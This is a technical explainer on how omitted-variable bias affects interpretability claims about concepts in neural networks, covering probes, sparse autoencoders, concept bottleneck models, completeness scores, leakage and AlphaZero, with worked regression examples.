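# How much model behaviour human concepts leave unexplained, and how to bound what can be concluded

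## Concepts inside a network and the problem of omitted variables

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes between input and output. In most of these explanations, researchers find a pattern in the numbers that goes with a concept, such as "this statement is true" or "this request is harmful", and use that concept to describe the network's behaviour. The description is never complete, because some of the network's state falls outside the named concepts. If that part influences the output and also correlates with one of the concepts, researchers who leave it out will attribute its influence to the concept. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. Economists have dealt with it for decades, since they can rarely measure everything that affects a wage or a vote, and they have developed ways to calculate how large the error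 could be.

### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them layer by layer. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called the activation, written h, which often contains several thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

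To use a model's behaviour in a regression, we have to express it as a single number, the outcome. The difference between two logits works well. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave a model factual statements to judge and took the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The model answers "True" when this difference is above zero.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding a concept in activations. Researchers collect activations for inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit a list of weights w so that the weighted sum w·h separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations contain information about the label in an easily readable form. But a probe may reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling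 Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers therefore introduced control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and check how well a probe learns them.

A probe needs a concept that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

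Here each d is a direction in activation space and each z is its strength on the given input, with nearly all the strengths at zero. The standard training objective penalises both the squared distance between h and its reconstruction and the total size of the strengths. A direction together with its strength on a given input is a dictionary feature. The dictionary Tiwari and colleagues used has 16,384 features.

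Researchers name a dictionary feature after finding it. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, they usually show a language model some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and ask what the strong ones share. They can then have a model mark new texts for the proposed concept and compare the marks with the feature's actual strengths. The label is therefore a hypothesis, scored by how well it predicts those strengths. With a probe, researchers start from the label and look for a direction that fits it.

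### What the concepts leave over

Either way, the activation splits into two parts:

h = (part assigned to concepts) + (remainder)

With probes, the directions for the chosen concepts span a concept subspace of the activation space. The concept part is the projection of h onto that subspace, and the remainder is the component of h perpendicular to it. With a dictionary, the concept part is the sum over the features the researcher chose to discuss. The remainder is all the other features plus the reconstruction error, which is rarely negligible (Tiwari and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.21 for their dictionary). One activation is only part of the network's state. Other token positions and layers also affect the output, and the information they carry belongs to the remainder unless a concept accounts for it.

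A perpendicular remainder can still cause problems, because the strengths of two perpendicular directions can be correlated across a set of inputs. Suppose that one direction tracks whether a statement is true and a second, perpendicular to it, tracks whether the statement concerns a famous city. If the true statements in the dataset are mostly about famous cities, the two strengths will rise and fall together.

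Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, address this dependence directly by trying to divide activation space into perpendicular subspaces whose contents are as independent as possible. There is some reason to expect such subspaces. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is known as superposition. In a toy network with 40 features and 12 dimensions, Huang and Hahn found that features which never occur together shared a subspace, and that separate groups of features were perpendicular to each other. Their procedure merges two subspaces when the measured dependence between them stays above a threshold. Dependence below the threshold remains, and it could be larger on a new dataset.

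Adding more concepts that people name in advance may not eliminate the unexplained remainder, because a network may use concepts that people have no words for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players and whose underlying idea nobody has yet spelled out. It also cites work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The paper takes the gap between human and machine concepts as a premise, and evidence from board games may not apply to chatbots. But even if the gap is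 small, one unnamed influence that varies with a named concept is enough to cause omitted-variable bias.

Dictionaries avoid the vocabulary problem but have others. The researcher chooses the number of features in an SAE, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes from the unknown number of features in the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. This limitation matters here because influences that always move together are the ones a regression most needs to separate. Finding a direction that works also does not show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request along a single direction, but the model may still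 represent refusal in other places that nobody has found.

### Regression, R² and partial R²

A linear regression models an outcome y as a constant plus a slope times each explanatory variable, using the constant and slopes that minimize the sum of squared errors. Let c be the strength of a concept on an input, as measured by a probe or a dictionary feature. The slope from regressing y on c is the average difference in y associated with a one-unit difference in c.

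R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the fit accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of y)

Partial R² asks what one further variable adds. Let r be a number drawn from the remainder, such as the strength of a direction that nobody has named. Then

partial R² of r given c = [R²(c and r) − R²(c)] / [1 − R²(c)]

The numerator is the extra variance explained by adding r, and the denominator is the variance that c leaves unexplained. If c alone explains 40 percent of the variance and c and r together explain 70 percent, the partial R² of r is 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* (2023) points out that this is the square of the partial correlation between y and r. It has no units, which is useful when judging whether a given strength is plausible for an unmeasured variable.

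### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that the full relation between the outcome, the concept and the remainder is

y = α + βc + γr + u

where u is an error that does not correlate with c or r. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, use the standard name for a regression that contains everything relevant, the long regression. The researcher has no r and runs the short one, y on c alone. To see what slope comes out, write r as the part that c predicts plus the part that it does not:

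r = κ + δc + v

Here δ is the slope from regressing r on c, and v does not correlate with c. Substituting this into the long regression gives

y = (α + γκ) + (β + γδ)c + (γv + u)

The last bracket does not correlate with c, so least squares returns the coefficient in the middle:

short coefficient = β + γδ

The short coefficient equals the long coefficient plus the effect of the omitted variable (γ) times the slope of the omitted variable on the included one (δ). The product γδ is the omitted-variable bias. Statisticians call this result Cochran's formula, from a 1938 paper, and *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) gives both names. If the regression includes other named concepts, the formula still holds, but δ is then the slope of r on c controlling for those concepts.

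In an invented example, c is a probe's reading of whether a statement is true, r is the familiarity of the statement's subject, and the true relation is y = c + 2r. Both c and r have variance 1, so δ equals their correlation, which is 0.5. The short slope is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, while the true slope is 1, so half of the apparent effect of truth comes from omitting familiarity.

The short regression does not reveal this problem. Its R² is 4/7, about 0.57, which most people would be pleased with. More data will not help, because standard errors shrink as the sample grows while the bias stays the same, as Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett observe in *sensemakr*. Other versions of the case are worse. If truth had no effect and y were simply 2r, the short slope would still be 1. If the relation were y = c + 2r but the correlation were −0.5, the short slope would be zero, and a concept with a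 real effect would appear to have none.

An economist omits ability from a wage regression because nobody recorded it. An interpretability researcher can record every activation but still has to omit something, partly because the probe computes c from h. If the regression includes all of h alongside c, c has no independent variation from which to estimate a slope. Including only the perpendicular remainder of h avoids this exact duplication, but it adds thousands of variables, and some combination of them may track c closely.

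Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that when two sets of variables have maximal correlation ρ, the squared error in the estimated effect of either can reach 1/(1 − ρ²) times the squared error in the model's predictions. At ρ = 0.95, this factor is about ten. A linear regression would also miss any nonlinear use the network makes of the remainder.

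Pfeuffer and colleagues treat shortcut learning as a case of omitted-variable bias. For example, a network may pick up a patient's sex from a brain scan and use it to predict a disorder. They correct the bias by adding the known covariate to the last layer. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) use bounds on omitted variables to put a limit on how badly a language model might perform on text unlike its training data. Neither paper concerns the coefficient on a probe or a dictionary feature. The same algebra applies there, since it holds for any variables with finite variance, but using it to judge claims about concepts inside a network is still largely a proposal.

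### Readable, correlated, causal

People make three different claims about a concept in a network, often in the same sentence: that it can be read from the activations, that it varies with the output, and that it drives the output. A probe's accuracy on new inputs supports the first claim, and a short regression supports the second. The third means that the output would change if the concept's strength changed and everything else stayed the same.

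Some concepts can be read from a model's activations but have only a weak or unreliable effect on its output when those activations are edited. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a direction in a Gemma model that shows whether an earlier gain or loss has been realised. The direction works on prompts not used to build it, but pushing activations along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between categories and their parents were linearly readable in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, editing the relevant directions often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

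Tiwari and colleagues decomposed a truth probe into dictionary features and removed groups of them. Removing features that had heavy probe weights and also strongly affected the output flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only had heavy probe weights flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The gap was narrower on held-out statements, at 12 percent against 8.5. A heavy probe weight is therefore a poor sign that a feature influences the output, though it has some value.

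Part of a network's state can also affect the output when a probe can read almost nothing from it. This matters more than the reverse case for judging what a remainder could contain undetected. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with others could change the model's answer.

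Omitted-variable bias can undermine the claim that a concept drives the output when the evidence is a regression slope. It doesn't affect whether the concept can be read from the activation, because a probe that predicts the label does so whatever else the activation contains, though the probe may be reading something that merely accompanies the label. Nor does it affect the correlation between the concept and the output. In the invented case, the short slope of 2 correctly gives the average difference in y between inputs whose c differs by one, but it is wrong as an estimate of the effect of changing c.

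The first step in making the causal claim is therefore to measure the remainder, and in particular how much of the output depends on it, because there is no bias if γ is zero. The second is to state the claim as a coefficient in a specific regression, with the outcome, controls and set of inputs written down, because the size of δ depends on all the inputs and controls chosen. The third is to bound the bias, for instance by calculating the robustness value, which is the smallest strength at which an omitted variable could overturn the result. The last is to intervene by changing the concept's strength and checking whether the output moves as far as the bounded coefficient allows.

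## Measuring how much behaviour named concepts leave out

The first step is to measure how much of the output the named concepts account for, most directly with an R². Researchers label a set of inputs with the concepts, regress the output on the labels, and count 1 − R² as the share left out. Unlike in a wage regression, little of that share is noise, because a network computes essentially the same logits every time it receives the same input. The rest comes from content outside the concepts, mistakes in the labels, or a regression with the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.

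Much of the published work studies classifiers and reports accuracy instead of R². Accuracy is easier to understand but is a cruder measure.

### Completeness scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for a set of concepts. They cut a trained classifier into a lower part, which turns the input into an activation, and an upper part, which turns the activation into an answer. For each input, they take the inner product of the activation with every concept's direction and set small values to zero, which gives a short list of concept scores. A small network g learns to turn these scores back into a full activation, and the unchanged upper part computes an answer from it. Then

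completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and a score of 0 means they do no better than random guessing.

For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90 percent accuracy, four concepts scored 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89 percent. Yeh and colleagues found these concepts by searching for directions that made the score high while keeping each one coherent, rather than by naming them in advance. They then looked at the phrases closest to each direction. Two directions corresponded to complaints and one to strong praise. The most common words near the fourth were "movies", "like" and "see".

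*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. Tang, Jiang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples establish a relation, corrupted the prompts, and then copied in part of the activation from the intact version. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8 percent of the lost accuracy, and copying the rest restored none. They inferred this subspace from the tasks, so its dimensions have no names either. A few well-chosen directions can evidently account for much of a network's behaviour, but these results don't show that a few human concepts can.

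Completeness also doesn't rise steadily as researchers add concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that answers yes when an odd number of concepts is present, where each concept is independently present in half of the inputs. The full set of concepts scores 1, but a set missing just one, such as 19 out of 20, scores 0 because the answer always depends on the missing concept.

The score has another weakness as a measure of behaviour, which is that it compares accuracy on the true labels. If the full network and the concept version each get 10 percent of reviews wrong, they could disagree on as many as 20 percent and still receive a score of 1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) restates the main term of the score with the network's own answer as the target. For one yes/no concept c and a yes/no answer coded as +1 or −1, it also proves a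 formula that makes training g unnecessary:

agreement = ½ + ½ × [|mean answer when c is present| × P(c present) + |mean answer when c is absent| × P(c absent)]

Suppose c is present in half of the inputs, and the network answers yes to 90 percent of inputs with c and 60 percent of those without. If yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, the mean answers are 0.8 and 0.2, so the agreement is 0.75. But always guessing yes, regardless of c, would also be right 75 percent of the time. By this measure the concept contributes nothing, although it raises the chance of a yes by 30 percentage points and has an R² of 0.12. A regression on a continuous outcome, such as a logit difference, would detect this effect.

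### Concept bottleneck models and the accuracy gap

A completeness score starts from an already trained network, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the concepts built in. The CBM predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. The accuracy gap is the accuracy of an unrestricted network on the same task minus the CBM's accuracy.

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports accuracies for both kinds of model on six image datasets, five of which are shown below. The last column is for concept embedding models, a looser design that gives each concept a vector instead of a single number.

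| Task | Named concepts | Unrestricted | CBM | Gap | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 2 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Coloured shapes | 5 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Bird species | 32 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Recipes from kitchen scenes | 20 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 55 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

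On the sixth dataset, which covers 50 kinds of animal, the gap was one point. The large gaps occur where the concepts are too coarse. In the digit task, the two concepts record only whether each digit is greater than three, and in the bird task, they record only whether each part of the bird is light or dark.

Hill and colleagues trained the unrestricted model as a separate network, without concepts. The gap therefore measures whether the concepts suffice for the task, not how much any given network relies on them. The unrestricted bird classifier might reach 0.80 without using light and dark parts.

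### Leakage and side channels

Some of the small gaps understate how much the concepts leave out. A CBM usually passes graded scores to its output layer, so a square might get 0.97 for "is a polygon" and a hexagon 0.99. The output layer can learn to use that difference, which carries information that isn't part of the concept. Researchers call this leakage.

Comparing a model's accuracy with the highest accuracy its named concepts allow can reveal leakage. In the digit task, each of the two digits runs from 0 to 6, giving 49 equally likely pairs. Someone who knew only whether each digit was greater than 3, and always guessed the most likely sum, would be right for 13 of those pairs, an accuracy of 0.27. The CBM's 0.23 is below this ceiling. The embedding model scores 0.92, so its vectors must contain more information than the two concepts. Hill and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on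 these vectors and found features that matched exact digits, such as "the top digit is 6". This leakage is a convenient source of finer concepts for them, but a serious source of error for anyone measuring how much behaviour the named concepts leave out.

The ordinary CBM seems to leak on the shapes task. There are 48 combinations of shape, colour and background, and the five concepts record whether the shape is a polygon and whether each colour is light or dark. If every colour counts as one or the other, the true concept labels sort the images into at most eight groups. If the combinations are also equally common, a predictor that knows only these labels can be right at most 8 times in 48, or 17 percent. The CBM reached 78 percent. Its concept predictions separated positive from negative images almost perfectly, so checking them would not have exposed the problem. The ImageNet result is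 suspicious too, because the 55 concepts are broad categories such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle", and object classes in the same categories have identical labels.

A weak predictor causes the opposite error, understating how much the concepts explain. Completeness is defined using the best possible predictor g, but Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, and a better one might have recovered more. A linear regression can recover nothing at all. In the odd-number example, a regression on all the concepts has an R² of zero, although together they determine the answer exactly.

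Leakage is more dangerous than a weak predictor when the goal is to bound a bias. It makes the remainder look too small, so any bound that depends on the remainder's size will be too tight. A weak predictor makes the remainder look too large, which only makes the bound too cautious. The safest design uses the true yes/no labels, a flexible predictor, and inputs that the predictor has not seen. Apart from chance errors, this design can only understate what the labels could predict.

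Some researchers accept that the concepts are incomplete and add a side channel, a second path that carries information around the bottleneck. Hill and colleagues tested post-hoc CBMs, which fit a concept layer to an existing network, with and without one. The side channel raised accuracy from 0.16 to 0.53 on the digit task, from 0.65 to 0.73 on birds and from 0.16 to 0.52 on kitchens. These gains roughly indicate how much the concepts left out, though all three models were still less accurate than the unrestricted network.

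A side channel does not necessarily correct the weights on the concepts. Suppose researchers fit the concept path first and then train the side channel on the concept path's errors. In the notation of the omitted-variable formula, the concept path has slope β + γδ and errors γv + u. The side channel can learn γv, the part of the remainder's influence that the concept does not predict, but the bias γδ stays in the concept's weight however accurate the combined model becomes. Training both paths together could remove the bias, but if the side channel receives the whole activation, it also receives the concept, and the split between the two paths becomes arbitrary.

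### Concept frustration

Even without leakage, a concept may predict the output well because it accompanies something else that matters. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, separate these contributions in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The answer is yes when a score τ is above zero, where

τ = ψ_k·χ_k + ψ_u·χ_u + η

Here χ_k is the list of known concepts, χ_u is the list of unknown ones, ψ_k and ψ_u are their weights, and η is noise with variance σ². The concepts are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. B_kk is the covariance matrix of the known concepts, and B_ku contains the covariances between the known and unknown concepts.

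A classifier that sees only χ_k does best by predicting the unknown concepts from the known ones. In a Gaussian model this prediction is a linear regression with slopes B_kk⁻¹B_ku. Substituting it into τ gives the weights of the best possible classifier:

φ = ψ_k + B_kk⁻¹B_ku ψ_u

This is the omitted-variable formula for several concepts at once. The long coefficients β are now ψ_k, the effects γ of the omitted variables are ψ_u, and the slopes δ of the omitted variables on the included ones are B_kk⁻¹B_ku. Parisini and colleagues derive φ to find the classifier's accuracy, but φ also shows how far the weights of a perfectly trained concept model can be from the true effects.

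The accuracy is

½ + (1/π) arctan √[(T1 + 2T2 + T3) / (T4 + σ²)]

with four terms:

- T1 = ψ_kᵀB_kkψ_k is the signal that comes from the known concepts themselves.
- T2 = ψ_kᵀB_kuψ_u is the overlap between the known and unknown signals. It is negative when they work against each other.
- T3 = ψ_uᵀB_ukB_kk⁻¹B_kuψ_u, where B_uk is B_ku transposed, is the part of the unknown signal that the known concepts can predict.
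- T4 is the part of the unknown signal that they cannot predict.

In the earlier example with truth and familiarity (y = c + 2r, with a correlation of 0.5), T1, T2 and T3 all equal 1 and T4 equals 3, so a classifier that uses only c is right 77 percent of the time. Of the 4 units in the numerator, only 1, from T1, is due to truth alone. With a correlation of −0.5, T2 becomes −1, the numerator falls to zero, and the classifier does no better than chance.

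The formula also converts accuracy into R². Since its numerator is the explained variance of τ and its denominator is the unexplained variance, accuracy equals ½ + (1/π) arcsin √R². An accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to an R² of only 0.65, and 90 percent to 0.90. This holds for Gaussian concepts and evenly split answers, but it suggests that a set of concepts can predict answers fairly accurately and still omit a substantial influence.

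Parisini and colleagues use "frustration" to mean a conflict between the signs of correlations. For example, on the surface of the Earth, moving closer to the North Pole means moving away from the South Pole. Someone who digs downwards gets closer to both, which makes no sense to a person without a concept of depth. Parisini and colleagues expected such conflicts to hurt concept models mainly through T2.

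They tested this on 600 simulated datasets with 50 concepts each, of which 10 to 40 were known. CBMs were right 78.3 percent of the time when known and unknown concepts were independent, 71.8 percent when their correlations agreed, and 69.9 percent when they conflicted. An unrestricted network reached about 93.5 percent in all three cases. Conflict lowered the CBM's accuracy by a median of 1.6 points compared with agreement, a small difference relative to the 15 to 24 point gap between the CBM and the unrestricted network.

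The theorem does not explain these results well. With independent concepts, T2 and T3 are both zero, so correlation should increase accuracy unless a negative T2 cancels out T3. In the simulations, T2 was on average close to zero and T3 was positive, yet the CBMs were less accurate with correlated concepts. The theorem assumes that the classifier receives the exact values of the known concepts, while the trained CBMs estimated them from activations. The mean squared error of these estimates rose from about 2 with independent concepts to 41 with agreement and 64 with conflict. These errors are probably the main reason accuracy fell.

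Parisini and colleagues also built a measure of frustration that compares a CBM's concept directions with the features of a sparse autoencoder, giving more weight to directions that affect the answer. It was 0.037 in the conflicting datasets, 0.028 in the agreeing ones and 0.016 in the independent ones, so a raised value could reflect any correlation with unknown concepts, not just conflict with them.

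They then tried the measure on two real tasks, each time withholding a concept and then restoring it. They used the concepts of positive and negative sentiment to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, and withheld the intensity of sentiment. To tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, they used white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and withheld a solid wing pattern. Restoring the withheld concept reduced average frustration from 0.045 to 0.005 for headlines and from 0.068 to 0.006 for birds.

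The evidence for both differences is weak (p = 0.0488 for each). Each test compares ten pairs of models from ten-fold cross-validation, but the models within a task share most of their training data, so the pairs are not independent. With ten pairs and no ties, 0.0488 is the largest p-value below 0.05 that the test can produce. Accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on headlines and from 0.64 to 0.76 on birds, but neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers also knew the missing concept beforehand and had picked it because its correlations conflicted with the others, so it remains open whether the measure can point to a concept that nobody has thought of.

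### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games, and people have centuries of chess vocabulary to compare it with. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) ran regressions in both directions between the network and human concepts. The two directions are easy to confuse.

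One approach is to predict human concepts from a model's activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted sparse linear probes to AlphaZero's activations on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation adds up human-defined parts such as material, mobility and king safety. After ten layers, the probe for Stockfish's total score had an R² above 0.75, leaving less than a quarter of the score's variance unexplained. Because this is a share of the variance in Stockfish's score, it doesn't limit how much of AlphaZero's behaviour human concepts could leave out. Some of the unexplained variance may be due to the probes, since a sparse probe can miss information that the network spreads over many squares of the board.

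This probe's errors followed a pattern. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where they were most extreme. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, White could capture the black queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately, while AlphaZero's network has to take some account of them itself. Examining the inputs with the largest errors is an easy way to find an omitted influence, and in this case people already had a name for it.

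Omitted-variable bias matters in the other direction, when concepts are used to predict the model's output. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value output, its estimate of how the game will end, from six Stockfish concepts. Material gained weight first, after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Their discussion of these weights gives no R², so we can't tell from it how much of the output the six concepts miss. The weights are also coefficients from a short regression, which leaves out other concepts, so the weight on threats, for example, may include part of the effect of a chance to capture the queen.

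In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people lack. They ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games, and counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. The raw positions were about equally varied, spanning 728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions, about 5 percent more than the 7,857 from human games. At a later layer that feeds into the choice of move, the difference was about 3.5 percent.

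They then searched for directions that separate the line of play AlphaZero chose from inferior alternatives, and filtered these candidates twice. The first filter kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6 percent. For the second, they regressed each remaining concept's direction on directions from human games and on directions from AlphaZero's games, and kept the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, leaving under 2 percent of the original candidates. The concepts taught to the four grandmasters mentioned earlier came from this group.

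This is reasonable evidence that AlphaZero has concepts outside ordinary chess vocabulary. But both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the "human" directions describe positions that people reach, which may differ from the concepts people think with. Counting directions also ignores how much each one affects the choice of move. An extra 5 percent of directions could be irrelevant to AlphaZero's play or could account for much of its strength. To find out, researchers would have to regress its output on the human concepts, as McGrath and colleagues did, and report the R² before and after adding the new ones.

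## Measuring how much behaviour a learned dictionary leaves out

A learned dictionary can cover far more of an activation than a list of human concepts can, but it still leaves a reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, where ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation h. Researchers judge how much this error matters by its share of the activation's variance, by how much worse the network predicts text when ĥ replaces h, or by its contribution to one particular output. The same dictionary can do very well on one measure and badly on another.

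### Variance, loss and error terms

The most common measure compares the variance of the error with the variance of the activation, each summed over all dimensions:

variance explained = 1 − (variance of e) / (variance of h)

This treats every direction alike, whether or not the network uses it. Loss recovered is closer to behaviour. A language model's loss is the average of −log(probability it gave to the token that actually came next), so lower is better. Researchers measure the loss with the activation intact, with the reconstruction in its place and with zeros in its place. They then compute, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) do in *Resurrecting the Salmon*,

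loss recovered = 1 − [loss(ĥ) − loss(h)] / [loss(0) − loss(h)]

Zeroing a whole activation can do so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction gets a high score. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a more demanding comparison, with earlier versions of the same model that had seen less training data. Replacing one feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) of the small model Pythia 160M with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the block's output from its input, raised the loss to that of a version trained on 25 percent of the data. Inserting an SAE raised the loss further, to that of a version trained on about 10 percent.

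Attribution graphs trace a single output back through the network. For one prompt, researchers replace the feedforward blocks with transcoders and add an error term wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real one. The result behaves exactly like the original model, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The graph connects input tokens, features and error terms to the output logits. An error term's direct contribution to a later node is

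contribution = g · e

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the later node changes as the activation changes. Researchers hold attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed when they compute gradients, as *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes, so that the contributions add up.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines two scores for a chosen set of features in an attribution graph. The replacement score is the share of the influence from input tokens to output logits that flows through those features. The completeness score is the share of the connections into the graph's nodes that start from those features, weighted by their influence on the output. If the set is the whole dictionary, error terms account for the amount by which either score falls short of 1.

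A dictionary can explain nearly all of an activation's variance and still miss most of the variance in a behaviour. In an invented example, an activation has two uncorrelated directions, h₁ with variance 99 and h₂ with variance 1, and a dictionary reconstructs h₁ perfectly but misses h₂. It therefore explains 99 percent of the activation's variance. When the network judges whether a statement is true, its output is y = 0.1h₁ + 3h₂. The variance of y is 0.01 × 99 + 9 × 1 = 9.99, and h₂ accounts for 9 of it, so the dictionary's error accounts for 90 percent of the variance in this behaviour. On an input with h₁ = 10 and h₂ = 1, the error contributes 3 of the 4 units of y.

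Loss recovered would not reveal the problem either. Suppose the network judges statements at 1 percent of tokens, and losing h₂ adds 0.5 to the loss there and nothing elsewhere. The average loss rises by 0.005. If zeroing the activation raises the average loss by 5, loss recovered is 99.9 percent.

Now suppose the dictionary captures h₂ and misses one unit of h₁'s variance instead. It still explains 99 percent of the variance, but the error carries only 0.1 percent of the variation in y. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features, yet each preserve an output that the other distorts.

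The useful quantity for omitted-variable bias is g·e, because researchers can compute it as a single number for every input. They could add it to a regression as the omitted variable, r, and see how much the concept's coefficient changes. This is a proposal rather than an established practice, and it would cover only the part of the remainder that passes through the reconstruction error at the chosen layers.

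### How the choice of coordinates changes the score

In many language models, a few tokens have extremely large activation values in a few dimensions. These massive activations make attention heads focus on those tokens, and they can take up nearly all of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

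unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along the main direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

Dictionaries reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the reported figure is roughly the error elsewhere multiplied by 1 − w. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside the main direction. Massive activations often depend little on the input, so most of what distinguishes one text from another probably lies outside the main direction, where the error is large. Zeroing an activation also removes the massive values, which is probably one reason it increases the loss so much and makes the loss recovered look so high.

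This affects some public dictionaries much more than others. The unexplained share outside the main direction was typically 2.1 times the reported share for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. For Qwen Scope, the ratio was about 99, but it fell to about 1.03 at the layers where Delisle and Tan discarded the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme values, much as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. For one GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio was 10.9 on raw activations and 1.03 after each token's activation was normalised.

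Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, proposes a test for such measures. A measurement meant to describe a network's function should not change when engineers change the network's internal coordinates without changing its outputs. A rotation is one such change. It preserves lengths, so it does not affect the total variance explained, but it can greatly change an average of R² over coordinates. In the invented example, the dictionary's R² is 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂, an average of 50 percent. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate has variance 50 and error variance 0.5, so the average is 99 percent. Karasan found a similar weakness in a popular method for counting the important components of a set of activations, where changing coordinates altered the count for 1,141 of 1,200 contexts.

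Stretching a coordinate changes even the total. If h₂ were ten times larger and the next layer gave it a tenth of the weight, y would be the same, but the dictionary would explain about half the variance (99/199). Normalisation steps limit this rescaling in a transformer, but researchers make a similar choice whenever they rescale activations before training or scoring a dictionary. When Delisle and Tan rescaled Qwen's activations to even out the variance across directions, the error outside the main direction fell by 39 percent, while the total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value. The contribution g·e stays the same under stretching, because stretching e shrinks g by the same factor.

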